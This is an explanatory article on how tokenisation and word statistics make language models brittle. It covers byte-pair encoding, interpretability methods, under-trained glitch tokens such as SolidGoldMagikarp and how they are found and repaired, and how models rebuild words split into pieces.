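# How tokenisation and word statistics make language models brittle when words are used in unusual ways

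## How a language model turns words into tokens and vectors

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every unit that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers train the model by running it on an enormous amount of writing and adjusting its internal numbers, a little at a time, to improve its predictions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all use models of this kind.

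A language model processes text as tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words, single characters or bytes. A separate program, the tokeniser, splits the text into tokens before the model receives it, and its rules stay fixed while the model trains. Instead of a definition, the model has a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token, and training adjusts those numbers according to the texts in which the token appears. This usually works well enough that users don't notice it. It can fail when a word appears in an unusual form or sense, such as a spelling that splits into odd pieces, a name that rarely appeared in the training text, or a contract that defines "month" in its own way. The model may then respond as if the text contained the usual word with its usual meaning.

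To find out where such an error comes from, researchers follow the word through the machine, beginning with the tokeniser.

### Splitting text by frequency

Early neural translation systems had a vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and looked up the rest in a separate dictionary. This worked badly for German, because German speakers build words like *Abwasserbehandlungsanlage* (sewage treatment plant) whenever they need one. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) avoided this problem by adapting byte-pair encoding, a 1994 compression algorithm, to split words into reusable pieces. Most language models still use this method.

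Their code contains a tiny corpus that shows the whole procedure: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. Write each word as separate letters plus an end marker (an underscore here), so that "low" becomes `l o w _`. Then count every pair of neighbours. The pair `e s` occurs in all six copies of "newest" and all three of "widest", which makes 9. The pairs `s t` and `t _` also reach 9, `w e` reaches 8 and `l o` reaches 7. The algorithm joins the most frequent pair, treats the result as one symbol from then on, and counts again. When counts tie, the code takes the pair that it met first. Ten rounds go like this:

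| Round | Pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `e` + `s` | 9 | `es` |
| 2 | `es` + `t` | 9 | `est` |
| 3 | `est` + `_` | 9 | `est_` |
| 4 | `l` + `o` | 7 | `lo` |
| 5 | `lo` + `w` | 7 | `low` |
| 6 | `n` + `e` | 6 | `ne` |
| 7 | `ne` + `w` | 6 | `new` |
| 8 | `new` + `est_` | 6 | `newest_` |
| 9 | `low` + `_` | 5 | `low_` |
| 10 | `w` + `i` | 3 | `wi` |

Each merge changes the pair counts for the next. After round 1, the `w` in "newest" is followed by `es` instead of `e`, so the count for `w e` drops from 8 to 2 and the pair, initially one of the most common, never becomes a token.

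The 11 starting symbols and 10 merges now give a vocabulary of 21 entries. Real tokenisers run the same loop for much longer. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives typical vocabulary sizes of 50,000, 100,000 or even 200,000 tokens, and notes that developers normally start from bytes instead of letters. A byte has only 256 possible values, so no text can fall outside the vocabulary.

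To split new text, the tokeniser breaks each word into letters and replays the merges in the order it learned them, without counting anything. For "lowest", which is not in the corpus, rounds 1 to 3 build `est_`, rounds 4 and 5 build `low`, and no later merge applies, so the result is `low` + `est_`.

That split looks like grammar, with a stem and a superlative ending. But the same rules split "nest" into `n` + `est_`, where `est_` is not a superlative ending. They split "lower" into `low` + `e` + `r` + `_`, even though the corpus contains the word, because two occurrences were too few for a further merge. Sennrich and colleagues print a second toy example with a different word list (low, lowest, newer, wider), in which "lower" splits into `low` + `er_`. The word means the same thing in both examples, but it is split differently because the frequencies around it differ.

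Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* that token boundaries in full-scale tokenisers, too, often reflect statistical accidents more than linguistic structure. How much this matters is debatable. They also relay other researchers' suggestion that more than 90% of common words are single tokens whichever tokeniser one picks. If so, odd splits affect only a small part of ordinary English input and occur mainly in rare words, names and other languages. In a Spanish recipe sentence that Jurafsky and Martin compare with its English translation, the 16 Spanish words take 33 tokens, with *hondo* ("deep") split into `h` + `ondo`, while all 14 English words stay whole.

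After all ten merges have run, `es`, `est`, `lo`, `ne` and `new` remain in the toy vocabulary but no longer occur in the corpus, because longer tokens have absorbed every copy. Sennrich and colleagues noticed a real case in their data, the fragment "safeguar", which had always merged into "safeguard". Such leftovers are one source of under-trained tokens, vocabulary entries that rarely or never appeared in a model's training data.

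Spaces and capitals also affect how a word is tokenised. Modern tokenisers usually attach a space to the front of the following word, whereas the toy example put a marker at the end. "Red", "red" and "red" with a space before it are therefore three different strings, and OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* notes that an encoding can represent them differently. In the tokeniser of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the programmer Simon Willison found that "The" is token 464 and "the" with a leading space is token 262. The numbers don't show that the two are related, so the model has to learn this from its training text. Sometimes the number of tokens changes too. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, GPT-4o's tokeniser splits "Anyhow" at the start of a sentence into two tokens but keeps "anyhow" after a space as one.

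None of these details can be assumed to hold from one model to the next, because a word that one model splits awkwardly may stay whole in its successor. Anthropic changed its tokeniser with Claude Opus 4.7. *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's estimate that the same input can now take up to about 1.35 times as many tokens.

### From token to prediction

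Under the toy split, the tokeniser turns "lowest" in the sentence "She chose the lowest" into two numbers, one for `low` and one for `est_`. The model looks up each number in a table with one row per token. The row is the token's embedding, a vector of typically a few thousand numbers. At this stage, the vector for `est_` is the same as it would be in "widest" or "nest".

The model learns those rows during training. Tokens that appear in similar contexts in the training text tend to end up with similar vectors. The model also links words that often occur near each other, such as "yellow" and "school bus". If a token rarely occurs, the model has few examples to learn from, and the token's row may never become useful.

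The two vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama2-7B, a model from Meta that researchers often use because anyone can inspect its internals. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. At each position *i* the model multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices to get a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*, and then computes, in the notation of lecture slides from UMass,

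$$\text{score}_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\text{softmax}_j(\text{score}_{ij}),\qquad a_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The score is high where the key at position *j* fits the query at position *i*. The softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. A layer runs several such operations, or heads, side by side.

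The condition *j* ≤ *i* restricts attention to the present position and earlier ones. So `est_` can receive information from `low` but not the reverse, and only the last of the word's positions can combine information from the whole word. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) report evidence in *From Tokens to Words* that models do put words back together there, a process that researchers call detokenisation. For the same reason, a sentence that gives a word a new meaning can alter the vectors at that word's positions only if it comes before the word.

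The other part of a layer, the MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a learned matrix, applies a simple non-linear function and multiplies the result by another matrix. Particular patterns in the incoming vector therefore trigger particular additions to it.

Additions is the right word, because neither part overwrites what was there. Each adds its output to the running vector at its position, the residual stream. McCormick (2025), in *Patterns and Messages*, stresses how simple this makes the whole: the vector that comes out is the input embedding plus everything the layers have contributed. Leaving aside some rescaling along the way,

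$$x_{\text{final}}=x_{\text{embedding}}+\sum_{l}\left(\text{attention}_l+\text{MLP}_l\right)$$

A token's embedding is therefore still a term in the final sum. Later layers can cancel it only by adding a vector that points in the opposite direction. When a prompt replaces a word's usual meaning with a new one, these layers must add the new meaning too.

After the last layer the model compares the final vector at the last position with an output vector for every token in the vocabulary. Each comparison yields a score, the logit *z*, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

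$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose that only three tokens could follow "She chose the lowest": "shelf" with a logit of 3, "price" with 1 and "bidder" with 0. Their probabilities would be about 84%, 11% and 4%. These probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against each of the other tokens by about 2.7, whatever the logits were before.

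### Reading the vectors, and changing them

Researchers cannot interpret a vector of four thousand numbers by eye, so they mostly rely on three methods, which support quite different conclusions.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors to test whether some property can be recovered from them. Kaplan and colleagues used one to test whether Llama2-7B represents real words differently from gibberish. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling tokens between the words, keeping tokens that typically begin or end words in those positions. The probe labelled each vector according to the four most similar vectors in its training set. It did little better than guessing in the model's first layers, but by layer 13 it was right 89% of the time.

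To check whether the probe had only learned which tokens tend to occur together, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test one token earlier, before the word was complete, and accuracy fell to 61%. This greatly strengthens the case that the vector at the last token contains something word-like. However, the model may not use the information a probe finds. With enough training data, a classifier can detect traces in a vector that no later layer uses.

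The logit lens uses no classifier. It treats the residual stream at a middle layer as if it were the final vector and compares it with the output vectors of the whole vocabulary to see which tokens score highest. Applying it at every layer shows how the prediction develops. Kaplan and colleagues used a variant that compares the vector with the input embeddings, because they wanted to identify the word a position currently represents rather than the next word. They split "cats" into `ca` + `ts` and looked for layers where the vector at `ts` was closest to the embedding of "cats".

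Such readings are easy to over-interpret. The middle layers of some models decode to English words even when both the question and the answer are in other languages, which suggests that the model works in English internally. A course page from Northeastern University lists reasons for doubt. The output vectors come from mostly English training data and might match almost any vector to English tokens. The pattern might also be a by-product of tokenisation. Even if the English is really there, the observation alone gives no evidence that the model uses it. The lens also can't name a word that is split into three tokens, because it can only name things that have a single vector in the vocabulary.

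For those words, Kaplan and colleagues copied the vector at the last token into a different prompt, which asked the model to repeat a word twice, and put the vector where the word should be. If the model writes out the original word, the vector was enough to specify it in the new prompt, but the model may not have relied on that vector when processing the original sentence.

Settling that requires interfering with the computation. The lecture slides *NLP1 Intro to Interpretability 2025* (2025) use the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", to which a model must add two digits. In their illustration, the model gives "35" a probability of 0.40. Setting the output of one component to zero lowers the probability to 0.15, so that component mattered. Zeroing is a crude test, however, because the rest of the model may never have received a zero at that point during training,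 and some of the drop may come from the unusual input.

Activation patching replaces an internal vector with one from another real run, instead of with zero. Researchers run the model on the sentence with 1732, then on the same sentence with 1701, and store the internal vectors from both runs. They then run the first sentence again, but insert the vector from the 1701 run at one chosen layer and position, and let the rest of the computation proceed as normal. Everything before the swap is unchanged, so any change in the answer is caused by the swap. If years such as 1710 now become likely, although they make no sense after 1732, the swapped vector was carrying the starting year to the output.

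That is why Minneker (2026), in *Interpretability*, distinguishes between probes, which give evidence about what a model represents, and patching, which gives causal evidence. The logit lens belongs with probes, since both only observe a run that has already happened. Patching can mislead when several parts of a model carry the same fact, because swapping one of them may change nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it plays no role. A successful patch is also evidence only about the pair of prompts tested, so a general claim needs many pairs.

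### Two ways to be brittle

A model is brittle about a word when its answer changes but should not. In the clearest case, the text stays the same and only the tokens change, so any change in the answer comes from the tokens. The toy vocabulary can spell "lowest" in twelve ways, from `low` + `est_` down to seven single symbols, but the tokeniser always produces the same one, called the canonical tokenisation. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues, 2025) gives a more realistic example: a tokeniser might always split "sampler" into `sam` + `pler`, though `s` + `ample` + `r` spells the same word. Models train on canonical tokenisations, so any other split is unfamiliar input, even though a human reader would see no difference. Users rarely change the split directly, but a typo, a capital letter or a missing space has a similar effect because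 it changes the tokens without changing the meaning.

In the opposite failure, the answer stays the same when it should change. If a prompt defines "red" as "go" in a certain game and then asks what a player should do at a red light, a brittle model answers "stop". The tokens are ordinary, but the lexical prior interferes. This is the model's preference for a word's usual meaning before the prompt redefines it. The logits show how much the new definition shifted the model towards "go". If "stop" starts 4 points ahead of "go" and the definition narrows the gap by 3, the odds of "go" over "stop" rise about twentyfold, but "stop" is still the most likely answer, so the output looks the same as if the model had ignored the definition.

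A model can score well on a test for one of these faults because it has the other. For example, a model that always used the usual meaning of each word would appear robust when words were respelled but would fail whenever they were redefined.

Both faults are easy to confuse with chance. Chat systems usually draw each token at random in proportion to its probability, append it and repeat, so the same prompt can yield different answers. With the probabilities from the "lowest" example, about one draw in six would produce something other than "shelf". Getting different answers from two prompts run once each therefore proves very little. A fair comparison requires running each prompt many times or reading the probabilities directly. Always taking the most probable token removes the randomness but can exaggerate small shifts in probability. When two answers have probabilities of 52% and 48%,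 almost any change to the prompt can flip the result.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly and taking the majority answer reduces chance errors, provided that the right answer is the most likely one. It does not help when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. If "stop" has a probability of 99% in the game where red means go, a hundred repetitions will return "stop" about ninety-nine times, and the majority answer will still be wrong.

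## Tokens the model barely saw in training: SolidGoldMagikarp

If a token hardly ever occurs in the training text, its embedding gets almost no useful adjustment, and a prompt that contains it can produce very strange output. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found such tokens by accident while clustering the embeddings of GPT models. To see what each cluster had in common, they looked up the token nearest to its centre. The same few tokens kept turning up for different clusters, including ` SolidGoldMagikarp` (the leading space is part of the token), ` TheNitromeFan` and `cloneembedreportprint`, even though they rarely belonged to those clusters.

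A web search for the strings turned up little, so Rumbelow and Watkins tried ChatGPT. When they asked it to repeat ` SolidGoldMagikarp`, it answered "distribute". It repeated ` TheNitromeFan` as "182" and ` guiActiveUn` as "reception". They regenerated the answers many times and got the same errors.

Rumbelow and Watkins could not adjust ChatGPT's randomness, so they switched to a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions and set it to always choose the most probable token. They tried twelve wordings of a request to repeat a string. Some replies were evasive, such as "I can't hear you". Others contained an unrelated word, spelled out letters that were not in the string, or insulted the user ("You're a jerk"). For ` guiActiveUn`, the model produced "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often, although at that setting it should give the same reply to the same prompt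 every time. They guessed that several continuations had almost identical logits, so tiny rounding errors determined which one the model produced.

They then tested all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary with the same kind of request, rechecked the failures with ChatGPT and ended up with 374 problem tokens. Only about 133 of those were "truly weird". The other 241 were mostly pieces of familiar words, such as `bsite`, which ChatGPT repeated as "website", and `ysics`, which became "physics". The model had plainly learned which word each of these pieces belongs to, but it rarely produced the piece alone. The distinction matters because later studies often count both groups as glitch tokens, and the studies' totals can differ by a factor of several hundred.

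By 14 February 2023 the trick no longer worked on ChatGPT, although older GPT-3 models still gave odd replies.

### Two bodies of text

Many of the strings seem to come from particular parts of the web. `BuyableInstoreAndOnline` and `inventoryQuantity` probably come from the back ends of online shops, and others from Reddit threads or the log files of computer games. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the tokeniser was built from text that included such pages, and that the developers filtered the model's training text more strictly. Byte-pair merges turn a string that a website repeats thousands of times into a single token. If the model's training text then leaves out that website, the token stays in the vocabulary but the model has no examples to learn it from.

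*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) shows that a single document can be enough to add odd tokens to a model's vocabulary. The developers of StarCoder2, a family of models for programming, published the text they used to build their tokeniser, so Land and Bartolo could trace some of its odd tokens to their origin. Several long ones came from a single document about Java variable names, which repeated a run of dummy Latin. Others, such as `Ostschwizertütsch`, came from a list of solutions for a word game, sorted by dialect.

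Training affects the input embedding of such a token differently from its output vector. Many models store the two in separate tables. In that case, a token that is absent from a batch of training text gets no learning signal for its input embedding $e_i$. The only thing that may still act on it is weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks the model's numbers slightly at every step:

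$$e_i \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,e_i$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay. If $\eta\lambda$ is 0.00003, an embedding that never receives any other update shrinks to about 5% of its original length after 100,000 steps. Without weight decay, it stays at its random starting value. In both cases, the embedding contains no information about the string.

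The output vector $o_i$ does change at every step, because the softmax includes every token in the vocabulary. Training raises the logit of the correct next token and lowers all the others. For a token that is never correct, the simplest form of the update is

$$o_i \leftarrow o_i - \eta\,p_i\,x$$

where $x$ is the final vector and $p_i$ the probability that the model gave the token. Over many steps this pushes all never-seen tokens in roughly the same direction, away from the average final vector, so their logits become very low. The model therefore has two separate problems with a request to repeat ` SolidGoldMagikarp`. The embedding doesn't identify the string on the way in, and the low logit makes the token a very unlikely choice on the way out.

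If a mismatch between the tokeniser's training text and the model's is the cause, models that share a vocabulary but train on different text should have different numbers of under-trained tokens. Land and Bartolo's counts fit this well. GPT-J and Phi-2 both use GPT-2's tokeniser but have their own training data. ` SolidGoldMagikarp` is a confirmed under-trained token in both, but not in either of the two GPT-2 models they tested. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose tokeniser was built from the model's own training dataset, has only 10 confirmed tokens. OLMo v1.7 uses the same tokeniser with different training data and has 178. These models also differ in size and training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training data, but the differences are hard to explain by the tokeniser alone.

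### Finding them without trying every prompt

Land and Bartolo's detection method begins by converting each token to text and tokenising that text again. If the original token doesn't come back, ordinary input can never produce that token, so they set it aside as unreachable. They also set aside tokens that contain only some of a character's bytes, since those can't stand alone in a prompt.

Next they rank the remaining tokens using the model's own weights. Where input and output vectors are separate, the length of the input embedding is enough, because weight decay leaves unused embeddings short. Some models, GPT-2 among them, use one table for both purposes. There the embedding of an unseen token also receives the pushes on the output side, so it need not be short, and the ranking relies on the common direction instead. It starts from a set $T$ of $n$ tokens that are almost certainly untrained,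 such as placeholders that developers reserved and never used, or byte values that never occur in valid text. Averaging the output vectors of these tokens gives a typical "untrained" direction $r$:

$$r=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\in T}o_j$$

Each token *i* then gets a score for how far the direction of its own output vector differs from $r$:

$$C_i=1-\frac{o_i\cdot r}{\lVert o_i\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert}$$

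A score of 0 means that the two vectors point the same way, and 1 means that they are at right angles. A low score suggests that the model barely saw the token in training.

Finally, Land and Bartolo test the 2% of tokens that rank as most suspicious, using three prompts that make repetition as easy as possible. One prompt describes a device that copies its input exactly, shows it copying the token again and again, and stops where the next copy should begin. The model gives an ordinary token a high probability at that point. They count a token as confirmed only if its probability stays below 1% in all three prompts.

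OLMo's training data is public, so the ranking can be checked against how often each token occurred in training. The scores tracked those counts across ten orders of magnitude. Of the 49,575 eligible tokens, 191 failed the repetition test, and 175 of those were in the top 2% of the ranking, so testing only this shortlist takes far less work and misses few failures.

| Model | Vocabulary | Tested | Confirmed | Share of vocabulary |
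|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 993 | 178 | 0.35% |
| Llama2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 | 0.06% |
| Llama3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 1.62% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | 1.23% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 | 0.31% |

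(OLMo's count varies between 175 and 179 with the indicator that does the ranking.)

Every model tested had some of these barely trained tokens. Larger vocabularies tend to have more, partly because developers extend them with rare material. Qwen's, for example, includes archaic Chinese characters and Korean syllables that are valid but never occur in normal text. Vocabulary size doesn't fully explain the differences, though, because the two Gemma models have equally large vocabularies and the smaller model has four times as many confirmed cases.

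Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, asked seven models to repeat each token, spell it with hyphens and count its characters. They labelled a token as a glitch token if a model failed any of these tasks, and found 7,895 among the 182,517 tokens of three tokenisers. Glitch tokens tended to lie close together in embedding space, so Li and colleagues built GlitchHunter, a tool that repeatedly picks out candidate clusters for testing. It needed 73% fewer queries than an exhaustive search. Its precision reached 99.44%, but its average recall was 63.20%, so it missed more than a third of the glitch tokens.

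We would expect these tokens to cluster if nothing in training distinguishes them from each other, but the cluster's location varies between models. Rumbelow and Watkins found the anomalous tokens close to the centre of all embeddings in GPT-J and about as far from it as possible in GPT-2 XL, and they had no good explanation. Land and Bartolo's account suggests a reason. GPT-J has separate input and output embedding tables, so training mostly leaves its unseen input embeddings alone, whereas GPT-2 uses a single table for both, which exposes them to the constant push on the output side. A search limited to the area near the centre would therefore find the tokens in GPT-J but miss them in GPT-2 XL.

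### Inside the layers

A bad embedding passes through the rest of the model before it affects the answer. *GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compared the chat version of Llama2-7B's internal values on prompts containing tokens it had failed to repeat with those on an equal number of prompts containing ordinary tokens. When plotted, the MLP values for ordinary tokens clustered tightly, while those for the failing tokens were widely scattered. The attention weights differed too. Both differences were largest in the later layers, roughly from layer 19 onwards, so the disturbance seems to grow as it passes through the model.

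Zhang and colleagues also shifted the MLP values for failing tokens towards the range that ordinary tokens produce, which repaired 50.06% of the failures on average across five models. In at least those cases, the unusual values helped cause the failures rather than just accompanying them.

However, Zhang and colleagues counted 6,425 of the model's 32,000 tokens as failing, a fifth of the vocabulary, while Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 in the base version of the same model. Zhang and colleagues asked for each token once and counted any inexact copy as a failure. Land and Bartolo counted only tokens that the model almost never produced even after many demonstrations. Most of the 6,425 are probably more like `bsite` than like ` SolidGoldMagikarp`, so the results from inside the layers may apply better to awkward word pieces than to untrained tokens.

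### Leftovers from longer words

Even when the tokeniser and the model learn from the same text, some tokens can end up rare because longer tokens that contain them are used instead. Sennrich and colleagues noticed this with the fragment "safeguar". The Qwen models' tokeniser has similar fragments, including ` includ`, ` delet` and ` tremend`. ` includ` is rarely used because ` include`, ` including` and ` includes` are also tokens.

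Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LiteToken*, identify leftovers with two measurements on a large sample of web text. The first is the ratio

$$R=\frac{F_1}{F_1+F_2}$$

where $F_1$ counts how often the token survives in the final tokenised text and $F_2$ how often a longer token has absorbed it. If ` includ` survived 10 times and disappeared into longer tokens 9,990 times, its ratio would be 0.001. A low ratio isn't sufficient, since useful pieces such as `re` or "perform" also spend much of their time inside longer tokens. So the second measurement is how varied the token's neighbours are. For the right-hand side this is the entropy

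$$S_{\text{right}}(t)=-\sum_{s}p(s\mid t)\,\log p(s\mid t)$$

where $p(s\mid t)$ is the share of the token's occurrences that have *s* immediately after them. The left side works the same way, and the smaller of the two values counts. Almost anything can follow `re`, but only a few endings follow ` includ`. Sun and colleagues label a token as a leftover if both its ratio and its entropy are low. By this definition, leftovers make up between 4% and 10% of the Latin-script tokens in six widely used tokenisers, including 5.07% for Qwen, 8.02% for the tokeniser that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o, and 10.36% for Gemma 3.

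Users can trigger these tokens with a simple typing error. "Assembly" is normally one token, but "asssembly", with an extra *s*, splits into `ass` + `sembly`, and `sembly` rarely appears as a separate token in training. Sun and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models on 10,000 questions with typing errors chosen to produce such rare tokens. They scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. F1 fell by 1.78 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and by 0.98 for the 32-billion-parameter model. These losses are small for a test designed to trigger rare tokens, and typical typing errors would presumably do less damage. The ordinary tokens in a question give the model plenty of context even when one token is rare, whereas a bare request to repeat a string gives it much less.

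Their remedy, LiteToken, removes the leftovers from the tokeniser without retraining the model. When a leftover turns up in a text, the program splits it into its parts and merges them again without using any leftovers. The Qwen tokeniser normally splits " corruptions" into ` cor` + `ruptions`, but with LiteToken it produces ` corruption` + `s`. The losses on the misspelled questions shrink to 0.82 and 0.29 points.

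Those smaller losses somewhat overstate LiteToken's benefit. On the misspelled questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 79.66 to 80.16 and the larger model's from 83.12 to 83.30. These gains are too small to explain all of the reduction in losses, which implies that scores on correctly spelled questions fell slightly, by up to about half a point.

### Repairs and current models

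A new tokeniser removes old under-trained tokens but can introduce new ones. Land and Bartolo tested commercial models, whose weights they could not inspect, by asking them to put each string in a list on its own line, unchanged. Claude 2.1 garbled some of the candidates they had picked from Claude 2's tokeniser, but none of these caused errors in the Claude 3 models, which seem to use a different tokeniser. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many strings, such as `useRalative` and `$PostalCodesNL`. GPT-4o has a new vocabulary, and Land and Bartolo found new under-trained tokens in it, including phrases that apparently come from Chinese advertisements.

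A developer who can't replace the tokeniser might delete the merge that creates a bad token, so that the text reaches the model in smaller pieces. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GlitchPatch* on two models, using the same three tasks as Li and colleagues (repeat, spell, count). It repaired 36.82% of the failing tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and 40.73% in Qwen3.8-27B, but it also broke 9.73% and 6.48%, respectively, of the tokens that had worked. For example, the tokeniser uses the token `rastructure` to build `Infrastructure`. Without the merge that creates `rastructure`, it splits `Infrastructure` into three pieces, and the model fails the test on that word. Because working tokens far outnumber failing ones, both models ended up with more failures than before.

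GlitchPatch avoids this by leaving the merges unchanged. After the tokeniser runs as normal, a lookup table replaces each known glitch token with other tokens that spell exactly the same text. To build the table, the program ranks different ways of spelling that text with tokens that passed all three tasks, based on how often their pieces, and pairs of neighbouring pieces, fail some extra tests. It then tries up to eight of the best spellings in full prompts, and keeps the best performer only if it also passes a separate set of confirmation prompts. Words like "Infrastructure" are unaffected because their tokens aren't in the table.

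Across ten models, this repaired 85.10% of the failing tokens on average. The best earlier method in the comparison, a small trained add-on called GlitchCleaner, repaired 70.73%. GlitchProber repaired 24.63%, about half the rate its developers had measured on other models. For 5% of the failing tokens in Qwen3.8-27B, no other combination of working tokens spells the same string.

In two reported cases, a model had learned about something but could not reach that information from one particular token. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a model asked about "fortawesome", a single glitch token, describes a game about building forts. With a space in the middle, the string becomes ordinary tokens, and the model correctly describes a library of icons. Li and colleagues report that an older OpenAI model answered correctly about the game studio "Nitrome" but began to discuss curry when the prompt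 contained the single token `TheNitrome`.

The 85% figure needs care because two of the three tasks are spelling and counting letters, which smaller pieces could make easier for any string, under-trained or not. But the average was 82.24% on the tokens that failed the repetition task, so the main result doesn't depend on letter counting. Results were more modest in tests closer to real use, where Tang and colleagues put glitch tokens into questions about named things, text to copy and program code. GlitchPatch raised average accuracy on these tests from 45.2% to 67.8% across five models.

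The same study has the most recent counts. Of the 248,320 tokens in Qwen3.8-27B's vocabulary, 16,884 (6.8%) failed the repetition task and 29,451 (11.9%) failed at least one of the three tasks. The shares were 8.3% and 13.75% for Gemma 4 31B, and 7.9% and 13.2% for GLM-4.7-Flash. Land and Bartolo's 2024 test was stricter, so these higher counts don't show that under-trained tokens have become far more common since then. Their test confirmed 556 tokens in Llama3 8B, whereas Tang and colleagues counted 11,733 repetition failures in its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. If the gap is similar in the newer models, tokens as bad as ` SolidGoldMagikarp` still make up well under one per cent of their vocabularies.

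The evidence for the leading commercial models is much weaker. Tang and colleagues write that the problem persists in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but they rely on forum posts, and at least one of these describes a different problem. In *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, the user Hruss reports that Claude Opus 5 gives very strange replies to the words "see the below" with a dash on the next line. The replies looked at first like other people's prompts. Hruss thinks the model treats the message as unfinished and continues it. Adding a few words supports this, since "see the story below" produces a story. The original prompt contains no rare strings, so the post is weak evidence that Opus 5 has under-trained tokens.

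## How a model rebuilds a word from its pieces: "advanced" split two ways

The word "advanced" is a single token in Llama2-7B's vocabulary, but Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, bypassed the tokeniser and split the word into two tokens in two different ways. After `ad` + `vanced`, the model made almost the same predictions as after the whole word, including "technology". After `advance` + `d`, it predicted "raft" and "iet", which make sense only if the `d` begins a word, as in "draft" and "diet". The model had apparently failed to join the `d` to "advance".

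The model rebuilds "advanced" from `ad` + `vanced` but not from `advance` + `d`. Most people would expect the opposite, because `advance` + `d` separates the verb from its ending, while `ad` + `vanced` breaks the word at a meaningless point. The difference arises in the early layers, where the model combines tokens into words (detokenisation).

### Comparing a split word with the whole one

To score how well the model rebuilds a word, Busigin and Pinter run it once on the single token and once on the pieces. They then take the vector for the whole word, $h_{\text{whole}}$, and the vector at the last piece, $h_{\text{split}}$, and compute their cosine similarity, which they call canonicity:

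$$\text{canonicity}=\frac{h_{\text{split}}\cdot h_{\text{whole}}}{\lVert h_{\text{split}}\rVert\,\lVert h_{\text{whole}}\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means that the two vectors point the same way. Both come from the second-to-last layer, because the final layer reshapes the vector to predict the next token. Here are three of the most extreme examples:

| Input | Canonicity | Most likely next token |
|---|---|---|
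| `shown` | (whole word) | "in" (21%) |
| `sh` + `own` | 0.96 | "in" (20%) |
| `show` + `n` | 0.29 | "ights" (4%) |
| `median` | (whole word) | " household" (11%) |
| `med` + `ian` | 0.92 | "et" (9%) |
| `media` + `n` | 0.26 | "ation" (16%) |
| `cried` | (whole word) | "out" (13%) |
| `c` + `ried` | 0.92 | "out" (15%) |
| `cr` + `ied` | 0.29 | "ie" (42%) |

After `media` + `n`, the model seems to be completing "nation". In the `med` + `ian` row, the top prediction differs from the whole word's despite a score of 0.92. Over the whole set of words, though, the score follows behaviour closely. The most likely next token is the same as for the whole word 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

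The score requires a whole-word vector for comparison, so Busigin and Pinter could use only words that also exist as one token, 8,933 for Llama2-7B. That excludes most rare words, technical terms and names, which always reach the model in pieces and for which detokenisation presumably matters most. A model might also represent a split word differently but just as effectively, and this would be scored as a partial failure on canonicity.

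### Swapping one component at a time

Attention and the MLP could both contribute to rebuilding a word. To separate their effects, Busigin and Pinter built pairs of split words that share one token. In each pair, the model rebuilds one word well and the other badly.

Some pairs share the last token. The model rebuilds "poor" well from `po` + `or` (canonicity 0.91) but "error" badly from `err` + `or` (0.48). The embedding at the last position is the same in both runs, so the information that distinguishes the two words there can only come from the first position, through attention. Other pairs share the first token. The model rebuilds "folder" well from `fo` + `lder` (0.94) but "food" badly from `fo` + `od` (0.51). Here attention can draw on the same first token in both runs, and the difference comes mainly from how the model processes the second.

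They then used activation patching, inserting one component's output from the successful run into the failed one. If they patch the run on `err` + `or` with a vector from `po` + `or`, the question is whether the model's later vectors come to resemble "poor". With *c* as the similarity to the successful word's whole-word vector, they report

$$\text{gap closed}=\frac{c_{\text{patched}}-c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}}-c_{\text{failed}}}$$

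When the pairs shared the last token, the attention output of layer 1 closed 53% of the gap, more than any other single component. Layer numbering starts at zero, so this is the model's second layer. On average, *c* rose from 0.44 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 in the successful run. No MLP closed more than 28% of the gap.

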